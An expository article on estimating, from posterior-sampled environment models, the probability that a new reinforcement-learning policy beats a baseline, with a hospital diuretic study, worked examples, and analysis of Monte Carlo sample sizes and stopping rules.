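# Estimating the probability that a new policy beats a baseline from sampled environment models

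## The choice between a known policy and a new one

Offline policy comparison uses existing records to judge whether a new policy, or rule for making repeated decisions, would do better than the current one. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with sequences of choices whose effects build up over time. The new policy has never run in the real setting, so there are no results to compare. An analyst can instead use the records to build a model of the setting and work out how each policy would perform in it. But many different models fit the same records, and the new policy may do better in some and worse in others. One response is to draw many models at random, the more probable ones more often, and count how often the new policy does better.

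### A treatment rule that no ward has tried

Loop diuretics are drugs that make the body excrete sodium and water. Hospitals give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has gathered in their lungs, but doctors vary a good deal in when they start and stop them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied the records of 36,570 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between 2015 and 2019. All the patients were adults who came in through the emergency department and needed extra oxygen within the first day. The researchers sorted each patient's condition into one of 60 states and reduced the doctor's daily decision to giving a loop diuretic or withholding it.

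The researchers computed a new treatment policy from the 2015–2018 records. In 58 of the 60 states, it either left the choice to the clinicians or recommended what most of them already did. For hospitalizations that passed through the other two states, the researchers estimated from the 2019 records that the policy would cut deaths from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). The study was retrospective, and nobody had yet treated a patient under the new policy.

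Medical researchers usually evaluate a new policy without trying it on patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Only three had tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone. Letting an algorithm learn by trial and error on patients would expose them to risks that only a formal trial could justify. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, mention crop management, where testing is difficult because the outcome may take years to appear and a bad change can do harm throughout.

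### The parts of the problem

The Michigan researchers described their problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states (here, the 60 patient conditions);
- a set of actions (give the drug or withhold it);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next after action a in state s;
- rewards (here 100 at the end for a patient discharged alive, −100 for one who died, and 0 on the way);
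- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for slightly less (here 0.99).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the patient got there.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value in a given MDP is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from the starting state, or averaged over starting states. For a policy π and an MDP M,

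V(π, M) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Under the Michigan rewards, and leaving the discount aside, a death rate of 6.2% corresponds to a value of 87.6, and each percentage point off the death rate adds 2.

The baseline policy, b, is the policy now in use. In Michigan it is the clinicians' behaviour, which the researchers estimated as the fraction of times clinicians gave the drug in each state. As a check, they computed the death rate that this estimated baseline implied for 2019 and got 6.2%, the same as the true rate. The candidate policy, c, is the new rule that might replace the baseline. The dataset, D, is a list of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The baseline usually produced the data, so they are scarcest for the actions it rarely takes, which are the ones that set a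 candidate apart.

### From counts to one model, and to many

Nobody knows the transition probabilities, and the simplest way to fill them in is to count. Write N(s, a) for the number of times that action a occurs in state s in the dataset, and N(s, a, s′) for the number of those occasions on which s′ came next. The maximum-likelihood model sets each probability to the observed share:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

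This is the MDP under which the recorded transitions were most probable. It ignores how much data a share is based on, so 2 out of 3 and 2,000 out of 3,000 give the same probability. A next state that never occurred gets probability zero, and the formula gives 0/0 for an action that nobody tried in some state. Data can be thin even in large hospital records. With 60 states and 2 actions there are 7,200 transition probabilities to estimate, and the Michigan training data held 226,178 time windows, or about 31 for each probability on average.

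The Bayesian alternative keeps a probability distribution over all the models that could be true. It starts with a prior, which expresses the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescaling gives the posterior. For the next state after a given action, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αᵢ for each possible next state. Its density at probabilities p₁, …, pₖ is proportional to the product of the pᵢ, each raised to the power αᵢ − 1. If the next states are observed n₁, …, nₖ times, the likelihood is proportional to the product of the pᵢ, each raised to the power nᵢ. The exponents add, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet, with parameters αᵢ + nᵢ. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes this update as adding the observed counts to the prior counts.

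*Beyond Confidence Regions*, a conference poster by Russel and Petrik, gives a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to one of three next states, worth 10, 5 and −1. Of the eleven such transitions in the dataset, four lead to the first state, six to the second and one to the third. The maximum-likelihood probabilities are therefore 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11, and the estimated value of taking the action is (40 + 30 − 1)/11, or about 6.27.

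The prior Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) treats every combination of the three probabilities as equally likely. Adding the counts gives the posterior Dirichlet(5, 7, 2). Its mean probabilities are 5/14, 7/14 and 2/14, and the value at those means is 5.93. This is lower than 6.27 because the prior acts like one imaginary visit to each next state, including the bad one, and with only eleven real visits, the imaginary ones noticeably change the value.

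Models drawn from the posterior vary around its mean. The poster shows two draws, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which put the value of the action at 5.4 and 7.4. Suppose the candidate takes this action and the baseline takes another, whose long record makes its value almost certainly 5.5. The candidate then wins in the maximum-likelihood model and in the second draw, but loses in the first.

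A full MDP needs one such draw for every state-action pair, or 120 draws in the Michigan case. Together, the draws make one sampled model. If the rewards are also unknown, they get their own prior. Treating the pairs as independent is the simplest choice, though not always the best. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, consider hierarchical priors more practical because they let data about one state inform the estimates for others. They also point out that sequential problems are especially sensitive to errors in the probabilities, because the errors accumulate from step to step. A policy's values in all states are (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, R is the vector of its expected rewards and I is the identity matrix, so an error in P affects every later step.

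### Chance within a model, and ignorance of the model

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use a pair of experiments to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, somebody runs the same policy several times in a single known MDP. The total reward differs from run to run because transitions and rewards are random, and this is called internal uncertainty. In the second, somebody draws several MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy many times in each, and records the average total reward for each MDP. The averages differ because the MDPs differ, and this is called parametric uncertainty. These terms are not standard. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) calls the first kind inherent uncertainty and the second model uncertainty.

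In the poster's example, with the probabilities fixed at their posterior means, the outcome of one run has a standard deviation of 3.6. The value, which varies only because the probabilities are unknown, has a posterior standard deviation of 0.94. More data reduces uncertainty about the model but barely changes the randomness of a single run. If the dataset were a hundred times larger, with the same proportions, the standard deviation of the value would fall to about 0.1, while that of a single run would still be 3.3.

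Even a large dataset can leave uncertainty about a policy's value. The slides for Mannor's 2007 talk, *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, describe a clothing retailer that had to decide which customers to send a catalogue. The firm had data on 1.7 million customers, whom the researchers modelled with 64 states. They drew 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each and estimated the average value from each one. The estimates had a standard deviation of $2, on values of roughly $24 to $31. A new policy that looked $1 better than the baseline on one subsample could therefore owe its lead to sampling error.

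The choice between a baseline and a candidate depends on this second kind of uncertainty. A policy's value is already an average over luck, and much of the luck cancels out in a hospital that treats thousands of patients, but a mistake in the model remains because it affects every patient. The spread of outcomes for a single patient is a separate question that requires studying internal uncertainty as well, as Li and colleagues do.

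### Where the question came from

The idea of judging a policy by its posterior probability of doing well dates from 2007. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, started from a practical complaint: a strategy's actual performance often differs a good deal from what its designer expected, because the model behind it was uncertain. They proposed a percentile criterion as a middle way between optimism and pessimism, and Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied it under several forms of uncertainty about rewards and transitions. The criterion is to choose the policy π and the number y that

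maximise y, subject to P(V(π, M) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

M is a model drawn from the posterior, and δ is the level of risk the decision-maker accepts. With δ = 0.05, the policy's value is at least y with posterior probability of at least 95%. Setting δ = 0.5 maximises the median value, and setting δ = 0 maximises the worst-case value.

This criterion evaluates one policy on its own, but someone who already has a working policy needs to compare it with the new one. Suppose the posterior puts equal weight on two models. In the first, where patients are sicker, the baseline is worth 80 and the candidate 82. In the second, the baseline is worth 90 and the candidate 92. The two policies' ranges mostly overlap, even though the candidate is better by 2 in both models. The comparison therefore requires evaluating both policies in the same model and taking the difference.

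Laroche and colleagues put the criterion in that relative form. Their task is safe policy improvement, which means finding, from fixed data, a policy that with high probability is no worse than the baseline beyond a stated tolerance. They begin from the problem of choosing the policy π that will

maximise E[V(π, M) | D], subject to P(V(π, M) ≥ V(b, M) − ζ | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

The objective is now to maximise the average value over the posterior, and the probability is a condition that the policy must meet. The tolerance ζ is the loss against the baseline that the decision-maker will accept. Under the Michigan rewards, again without the discount, ζ = 1 would allow half a percentage point of extra deaths.

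Laroche and colleagues wanted to find the best of all policies that meet the condition, which is computationally hard. When there is already a single candidate, c, no search is needed, and only the probability in the condition has to be estimated, with c in place of π. This is the probability of improvement with margin m = −ζ. A decision-maker who wants a real gain before switching sets m above zero instead.

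Mannor's slides list the main ways of responding to an unknown model: ignore the uncertainty and hope for the best, expect the worst, or put probabilities on the models and aim to do well "most of the time". For one baseline and one candidate, these lead to three decision rules. The best-estimate rule is to switch if the candidate has the higher value in a single estimated model, or the higher average value over the posterior. The probability-of-improvement rule is to switch if the posterior probability that V(c, M) exceeds V(b, M) by at least m reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. The worst-case rule is to switch only if the candidate is good enough in every MDP in a plausible set, which is built from the data to contain the true MDP with a stated confidence.

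## How sampled models give a probability of improvement

An analyst can estimate the probability of improvement as the fraction of sampled models in which the candidate policy beats the baseline. For most MDPs no simple formula gives this probability, because a policy's value depends on many uncertain transition probabilities.

### A two-step example

An invented problem shows the calculation at a size that a reader can check by hand. From the starting state, the decision-maker takes action a or action b. Either action may lead to a state called G. If it does not, the episode ends with nothing. In G there is only one action, which pays 1 or 0, and there is no discounting. The dataset holds 120 episodes:

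- action a reached G in 60 of 100 tries;
- action b reached G in 18 of 20 tries;
- the shared action in G paid 1 in 62 of 78 tries.

The baseline policy takes action a and the candidate takes action b. (In V(b, M), b still stands for the baseline policy, not the action.) As in most real datasets, the candidate relies on the action with less data.

Three probabilities are unknown: p_a and p_b, the chances of reaching G by each action, and q, the chance that G pays. With only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution becomes the Beta distribution, and a uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Adding the successes and failures gives these posteriors:

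| Unknown | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_a | Beta(61, 41) | 0.598 | 0.048 |
| p_b | Beta(19, 3) | 0.864 | 0.072 |
| q | Beta(63, 17) | 0.788 | 0.045 |

The baseline is worth q × p_a and the candidate q × p_b, so the difference in value is q(p_b − p_a). Its posterior mean is 0.788 × 0.266, or about 0.21.

### The calculation

For any MDP with a finite number of states and actions, the procedure has five steps.

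1. Draw K models, M₁ to M_K, from the posterior. For each state-action pair's Dirichlet distribution, a computer can draw one gamma-distributed random number for each next state, using that state's Dirichlet parameter as the shape, and then divide each number by their total.
2. In each model M_k, compute the baseline's value V(b, M_k) and the candidate's value V(c, M_k).
3. Take the difference, D_k = V(c, M_k) − V(b, M_k).
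4. Record I_k = 1 if D_k is at least m, and I_k = 0 otherwise.
5. Average the K records. The estimated probability of improvement is (I₁ + … + I_K)/K.

In *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020) give this estimator for two fixed policies, with a margin of zero. In a sepsis application with 1,000 patient states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses, they drew 500 models to show the spread of each policy's value.

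The table below applies steps 2 to 4 to the example with m = 0.05. The five draws are illustrative, chosen by hand to include a failure.

| Draw | p_a | p_b | q | Baseline | Candidate | Difference | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.704 | 0.224 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.407 | 0.673 | 0.266 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.541 | 0.582 | 0.041 | 0 |
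| 4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.441 | 0.631 | 0.190 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.527 | 0.791 | 0.264 | 1 |

In draw 3 the candidate is still better, but by less than the margin. In a real run, only about one draw in fifty would fall short of the margin. The difference has a posterior mean of 0.209 and a standard deviation of 0.069, so the margin of 0.05 is (0.209 − 0.05)/0.069 ≈ 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. If the difference were normally distributed, the probability of improvement would be about 0.99. Numerical integration over the three Beta distributions gives 0.98. The normal approximation is slightly too high because, after 20 tries of action b, the posterior for p_b has a long tail of low values.

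### Why the share of wins estimates a probability

Each record I_k is an indicator, a number that equals 1 when an event happens and 0 when it does not. If the event has probability P, the indicator's expected value is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P. The average of many independent indicators approaches this value, so the share of wins approaches the probability that the candidate wins by m in a model drawn from the posterior.

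A decision-maker cares about the true MDP, and a lemma that Sonabend-W and colleagues take from earlier work supplies the connection. Suppose that the prior correctly describes the distribution from which the true MDP, M\*, came. Once the data are known, M\* and a sampled model M_k then have the same distribution, so

E[g(M\*) | D] = E[g(M_k) | D]

for any function g that the data fix. If g is the indicator of a win by m, the left side is the probability of improvement and the right side is the quantity that the average estimates. The Monte Carlo error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Drawing more models does nothing about the uncertainty that a short dataset leaves.

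The lemma requires g to be fixed before the draws. If an analyst tries fifty candidates on the same K models and keeps the one with the most wins, that candidate's share of wins will tend to be too high, because it was selected partly by luck in those draws. Sonabend-W and colleagues build a policy by testing actions state by state. To guard against this bias, they choose each action with one half of the sampled models and test it with the other half.

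Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, describe a closely related probability using sets of parameter values. They compare several designs for a system, such as a service operation, by simulating all of them under the same uncertain inputs. A design's "favorable set" contains every parameter value under which that design is the best. Data change the posterior probability of this set but not which values it contains. In the two-step example, the corresponding set for m = 0.05 contains all triples (p_a, p_b, q) with q(p_b − p_a) ≥ 0.05, and sampling estimates its posterior probability.

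### Exact values

In a finite MDP, an analyst can compute both values in step 2 exactly. The value of a state under a policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, which Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, write for a policy that takes action π(s) in state s as

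V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. There is one equation for each state, and all of them are linear in the unknown values. The Michigan problem, with its 60 states, gives 60 equations in 60 unknowns. Solving n such equations by elimination takes roughly 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, or about 144,000 for 60 states and 670 million for 1,000. An ordinary computer can do this for thousands of sampled models. If episodes have a fixed length, it is simpler to work backwards from the last step. In the example, G is worth q, and so the start is worth p_a × q or p_b × q.

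When episodes can begin in different states, the order of averaging and comparing matters. The definition of value in use here averages over starting states first, and the analyst then compares the two averages. Sonabend-W and colleagues instead write the probability for two policies as

Σ P₀(s) P(V(first policy, s) > V(second policy, s) | D),

where P₀(s) is the chance of starting in s. This is the probability that the first policy is better from a randomly chosen starting state. Suppose half the patients arrive severely ill and half mildly ill, and in every sampled model the candidate gains 10 for the severe cases and loses 1 for the mild ones. It is better by 4.5 on average in every model, so its probability of improvement at m = 0 is 1. The formula above gives one half. For a hospital that must adopt a single policy for everybody, the comparison of averages is the relevant one, though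 the other would reveal that some patients lose.

### What simulated runs do to the indicator

If the state is continuous, or there are too many states to solve the equations practically, the analyst can simulate. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy in a sampled model, and the average total reward over n rollouts estimates the policy's value in that model. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with simulated robots. They train a collection of neural networks to stand in for draws from the posterior, run the policy in them, and use the median total reward as their prediction. The spread of the totals indicates how reliable the prediction is.

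Rollouts add noise, but it cancels when the aim is a policy's average value over the posterior, so even one rollout per model gives an unbiased estimate. Sonabend-W and colleagues estimate values this way, following a single random path through each sampled model. The indicator, however, depends only on whether the difference exceeds the margin. Noise can turn a win into a loss or vice versa, and when wins are much more common than losses, these errors do not cancel.

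The effect is large in the two-step example. With one rollout per policy, each run returns 0 or 1, and the candidate wins only if its run returns 1 and the baseline's returns 0. Averaged over the posterior, this happens with probability 0.36. Even with a million sampled models, the estimate would stay very close to 0.36, although the probability of improvement is 0.98. Averaging more rollouts in each model reduces the error. Under the normal approximation, the expected share of wins is about 0.76 with 10 rollouts per policy, 0.95 with 100 and just under 0.99 with 1,000. The same approximation gives 0.99 when the policies' exact values are used.

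The procedure in the appendix of Sonabend-W and colleagues has this weakness because it applies the indicator directly to single-path totals. Their convergence proof relies on the lemma about functions of the model. A policy's value is such a function, but a single-path total is not, because it also depends on chance along the path. The estimator is sound if the analyst replaces those totals with exact values or with averages over many rollouts.

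Financial risk managers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that a portfolio's expected loss, itself the result of a simulation, will pass a threshold. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, restate a theorem of Gordy and Juneja on the resulting bias. In the notation used here, let f(m) be the posterior density of the true difference at the margin, and let σ²(m) be the variance of the difference between one pair of rollouts, in models where the true difference is m. Under smoothness conditions, the leading part of the bias has a size of at most

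(1/2n) × |d/dm [f(m) σ²(m)]|.

The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the example, it is about 3/n, which matches the shortfall of 0.003 at 1,000 rollouts.

Reducing the bias takes more computing time. Xu and Wang report that, with plain nested simulation, the total work for a typical error of ε grows as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times the work. With exact values, halving the error takes four times as many models. They credit Broadie and colleagues with a way to reduce the work by dividing the rollouts unevenly across the models. If a model's estimated difference is far from the margin, a few rollouts are enough to tell which side it is on, and the rest can go to models whose difference is close to the margin.

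Another way to save computation is to give both policies the same random numbers. In the example, one random number can determine whether each policy's run reaches G, and a second can determine whether G pays. Sharing these numbers reduces the variance of the difference between the two runs' returns from about 0.46 to 0.16.

### Why both policies need the same model

The true environment has one value of q, which applies to both policies. If G yields a reward less often than estimated from the data, both the baseline and the candidate earn less. Evaluating them in separate models adds variation that is irrelevant to the choice between them.

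Suppose the analyst values the candidate in a model where q is 0.70 and the baseline in another where q is 0.88, with p_a = 0.60 and p_b = 0.86 in both. The candidate's value is 0.602 and the baseline's is 0.528, a lead of 0.07. In a single model with q = 0.79 and the same p_a and p_b, the lead is 0.21, so the mismatch in q removes about two-thirds of the candidate's advantage.

The general rule comes from the variance of a difference:

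Var(V(c) − V(b)) = Var(V(c)) + Var(V(b)) − 2 Cov(V(c), V(b)).

Evaluating the two policies on separate draws of the model sets the covariance between their values to zero. In the example, the two values have a correlation of about 0.33, and dropping the covariance raises the standard deviation of their difference from 0.069 to 0.083. For a margin of m = 0.05, the normal approximation to the probability of exceeding the margin falls from about 0.99 to about 0.97. This calculation error alone more than doubles the estimated chance of missing the margin.

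Separate draws do more harm when the policies share more of their uncertainty. In the earlier example with two equally likely models, the candidate's 82 and 92 beat the baseline's 80 and 90. With separate draws, the candidate loses whenever its 82 is compared with the baseline's 90, so its probability of improvement at m = 0 drops from 1 to 0.75. But if some unknown feature of the environment helps one policy and hurts the other, the covariance is negative, and separate draws make the comparison look more certain than it is.

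Dependence between the two values also appears in problems with only one step, such as contextual bandits, where the action affects the immediate reward but not the next state. In *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026), the joint posterior of a new policy and a baseline shows clearly that their values are not independent. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) assume independence in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*. They estimate a distribution for each policy's value directly from the data, without modelling the environment, because errors in a model tend to build up from step to step. Their method can still give the probability that one policy is worse than another, but it leaves out any covariance between their values because the policies don't share a sampled model.

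### Setting the margin

The margin m is a gain in value, while the tolerance ζ of safe policy improvement is an accepted loss, so m = −ζ. Accepting a loss of 0.05, for example, means m = −0.05. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) restates a guarantee from Laroche and colleagues in which ζ is an error term minus the estimated gain over the baseline. The error term shrinks as the data grow. If the estimated gain exceeds the error term, ζ is negative and the result guarantees a real improvement.

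If the candidate follows the baseline in every state it can reach, the difference is zero in every model. Step 4 counts a difference of at least m as a win, so this candidate gets a probability of 1 when the margin m is zero. With any positive margin, the probability is 0.

The margin should be in units that mean something to the person who decides. In the two-step example, m = 0.05 asks for five more payments per hundred episodes. An analyst can compute the probability for many margins from the same K differences, without drawing any new models. In the example, it falls as follows:

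| Margin m | Normal approximation | Numerical integration |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The probability changes little while the margin is well below the average gain of 0.21, then drops steeply around it. A decision-maker with a 95% threshold would switch at m = 0.05 and stay with the baseline at m = 0.10. The largest margin that meets the threshold is about 0.09, which is the fifth percentile of the difference. This is Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, applied to the gain over the baseline instead of to one policy's value. Because such a small change in m can reverse the decision, the decision-maker should fix the margin before seeing the probabilities.

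## How many sampled models are enough

The share of K sampled models in which the new policy beats the baseline is only an estimate of the probability of improvement. An analyst who gets 0.96 from a hundred models may get 0.93 from the next hundred, which matters if the threshold for switching is 0.95. The number of models needed depends on how accurate the estimate must be for the decision, and above all on how close the probability is to the threshold.

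### The standard error

Write p for the probability of improvement. Each record is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of the squared record is also p, and the record's variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging K independent records divides the variance by K. The standard error, which is the typical size of the Monte Carlo error, is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/K).

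| Models (K) | p = 0.50 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true probability, p. If p is 0.95, most runs of 1,000 models will give an estimate between 0.936 and 0.964, and most runs of 10,000 will give one between 0.946 and 0.954. Each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many models.

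The sampling error in the probability also causes error in the largest margin that meets a 95% threshold. In the two-step example, that margin was about 0.09, and near it the probability falls by roughly 0.013 for each 0.01 added to the margin. With 1,000 models, the standard error of 0.007 in the probability therefore gives a standard error of about 0.005 in the margin.

### A bound that holds for every probability

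The standard error depends on p, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this difficulty. For independent records between 0 and 1, it limits the chance that their average misses p by ε or more to at most 2 exp(−2Kε²), whatever p is. Setting this limit equal to an accepted risk η and solving for K gives

K ≥ ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

With η = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 models for an error below 0.05 and 18,445 for an error below 0.01. These numbers are often larger than necessary. If p is 0.95, about 73 and 1,825 models are enough according to the standard error approximation. Hoeffding's numbers are larger because they must also hold for p = 0.5, where the records vary most, and because the inequality is a strict guarantee rather than an approximation.

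### When every draw favours the candidate

A draw is a failure if the candidate does not beat the baseline by the margin. If the failure probability is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no failures in K draws is at most 0.95^K, which is 0.051 for 58 draws and 0.048 for 59. So 59 draws without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 5%. The failure probability is a posterior probability about the environment, and the confidence level is the minimum chance that the sampling would reveal a failure if that probability were 5% or more.

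Showing that the failure probability is below 1% takes 299 draws with no failures. For the 5% limit, allowing one failure raises the requirement from 59 draws to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The analyst has to choose one of these plans beforehand. Starting with 59 draws, seeing a failure and then extending the run to 93 gives the analyst two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

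Requiring 59 draws with no failures is a test that takes little compute, but a good candidate often fails it. In the two-step example at m = 0.05, the probability of improvement is 0.98, but only about 30% of runs of 59 draws contain no failures.

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) use the same arithmetic in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, as part of what engineers call the scenario approach. They study MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on uncertain parameters, such as the wind around a delivery drone. They draw many parameter values, solve the MDP for each, and bound the probability that a new draw will meet a requirement. If all the draws meet it, the number needed for a lower bound of η at confidence β is ln(1 − β)/ln η, rounded up. Here η is the lower bound, not Hoeffding's risk. Setting both η and β to 95% gives 59 draws again.

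Their formula still holds if the analyst sets the requirement after sampling, by a fixed rule. In a policy comparison, the rule could be to take the smallest of the 59 differences in value as the margin. With 95% confidence, the candidate then has a probability of at least 95% of beating the baseline by at least that margin. The resulting margin is cautious, typically around 0.03 in the two-step example, where the largest margin that meets the threshold is about 0.09.

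Badings and colleagues give a second theorem for a requirement fixed in advance, which allows failures but divides the accepted error by the number of draws. With 20 failures in 100 draws, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.654 on the probability of success at 90% confidence, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 0.74. If the analyst has fixed the margin and the number of draws, the binomial calculation is valid and there is no reason to accept the looser bound.

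### The distance from the threshold

A decision-maker with a 95% threshold doesn't need to know whether p is 0.70 or 0.72. Either way, the baseline stays. What matters is when the estimate becomes precise enough to show on which side of the threshold p lies. Write λ for the threshold. A 95% interval around the estimate is about as wide on each side as the gap between p and λ when

K ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − λ)².

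For λ = 0.95, the required number of models is about 1,500 when p = 0.96 and about 179,000 when p = 0.951. When p = 0.70 it is 13, which is too few for the approximation to be accurate, but a few dozen draws would clearly be enough.

Even 1,500 models may not be enough in the first case, because the estimate will fall below 0.96 about half the time and the interval around it will then contain 0.95. It takes about 3,000 models to have an 80% chance that the interval excludes 0.95.

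Badings and colleagues saw this effect in a model of an error-tolerant circuit. The best lower bound they could compute on the probability that the circuit misses its requirement was 0.747, and earlier work had given 0.733. They tested the claim that the probability is at least 0.733 with samples of increasing size. The average confidence in the claim was 1% with 1,000 samples, 7% with 5,000, 38% with 10,000 and 98% with 25,000. The claim was true, but 0.733 was too close to the actual value for it to be confirmed with small samples.

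### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The analyst cannot calculate the right K beforehand because it depends on p, which is unknown. They can instead draw models in batches and stop when the threshold lies outside the interval. Wilson (2024) developed such a scheme for Bayesian optimisation in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best setting of an expensive process, such as a chemical synthesis, by fitting a probabilistic model to the results so far. Wilson wanted to end the search once a setting was probably close enough to the best one, so he drew random functions from the model and counted how often the setting was within a chosen distance of the optimum. To compare policies, the analyst can use the same scheme but count how often the candidate beats the baseline by m in a sampled MDP.

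The scheme uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution. After k wins in n draws, the lower limit is the value of p at which k or more wins would have probability d/2, and the upper limit is the value at which k or fewer wins would have that probability. The interval contains the true p with probability at least 1 − d. It remains valid near 0 and 1, where the normal approximation is poor and where the thresholds for switching usually lie.

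The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 64 models and count the wins.
2. Compute the interval.
3. If the threshold lies outside it, stop. Switch if the whole interval is above the threshold, and keep the baseline if it is below.
4. Otherwise, increase the total number of draws by half and return to step 2.

Every look at the data is another opportunity for a wrong answer, so the intervals cannot all use d = 0.05. Wilson sets a total allowance for wrong decisions, δ, and gives the jth look a share of it:

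d_j = (δ/11) × j^(−1.1).

The shares add up to less than δ however many looks there are. The chance that any of the intervals misses p is at most the sum of their separate chances of missing it, so the decision is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The shares shrink slowly, and increasing the total number of draws by half between looks keeps the number of looks small. However, a run may use up to one and a half times as many draws as it needed.

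The table applies this schedule to a threshold of 0.95 with δ = 0.05. It shows how many failures lead to each decision.

| Draws so far | Switch if failures are at most | Keep the baseline if failures are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | not possible | 10 |
| 96 | not possible | 13 |
| 144 | 0 | 18 |
| 216 | 1 | 24 |
| 324 | 4 | 32 |
| 486 | 9 | 43 |
| 729 | 17 | 59 |

A candidate with p = 0.70 fails in about 19 of the first 64 draws, so the procedure almost always rejects it at the first look. Approval takes at least 144 draws, even if the candidate never fails, compared with 59 in the single test, because the analyst can check the results more than once. In the two-step example at m = 0.05, failures make up about 2% of draws, and a typical run ends in a switch after 486 or 729 draws. At m = 0.10, where p is 0.93, a run typically takes around 2,000 draws to reject the candidate.

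If p equals the threshold, the procedure may never stop, so it needs a cap on the number of draws. Wilson limited most tests to 1,000 draws and then used the current estimate, even when the interval still contained the threshold and the guarantee no longer applied. An analyst comparing policies could keep the baseline in that case. With 10,000 draws and the schedule above, an unresolved test means that p is within about 0.01 of the threshold, and few people choose a threshold that precisely.

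The allowance δ adds to the risk that the threshold already accepts. With a threshold of 0.95, a switch carries up to a 5% posterior probability of missing the margin, and the test adds up to a 5% chance of misreading p. To keep the total at 5%, Wilson splits it equally by testing against 0.975 and setting δ to 2.5%.

### The numbers that researchers use

Published sample counts vary widely. Sonabend-W and colleagues used 250 sampled models to plot the posterior values of single actions in a small test problem and 500 for their sepsis plots. These counts are enough to show the shape of a distribution, but they are less suitable for testing a probability against a strict threshold, because with 500 models the standard error at p = 0.95 is about 0.01.

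Their method also uses sampled models to decide, in each state, whether to depart from the clinicians' action. It departs only if the share of contrary draws is below a threshold, which they set at 1%, 5% or 10%. They don't state in their appendix how many models they drew for this step. If they drew 250, they would use 125 to choose the action and 125 to test it. One contrary draw in 125 is 0.8% and two are 1.6%, so the 1% test would pass with at most one contrary draw.

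Such a test is very noisy. If the true probability of a contrary draw were 3%, the action would still pass about 11% of the time. If it were 0.5%, the action would fail about 13% of the time. The sepsis problem has 1,000 states and 10 time steps, so it can require as many as 10,000 of these tests. The results of hundreds of them could easily be due to chance.

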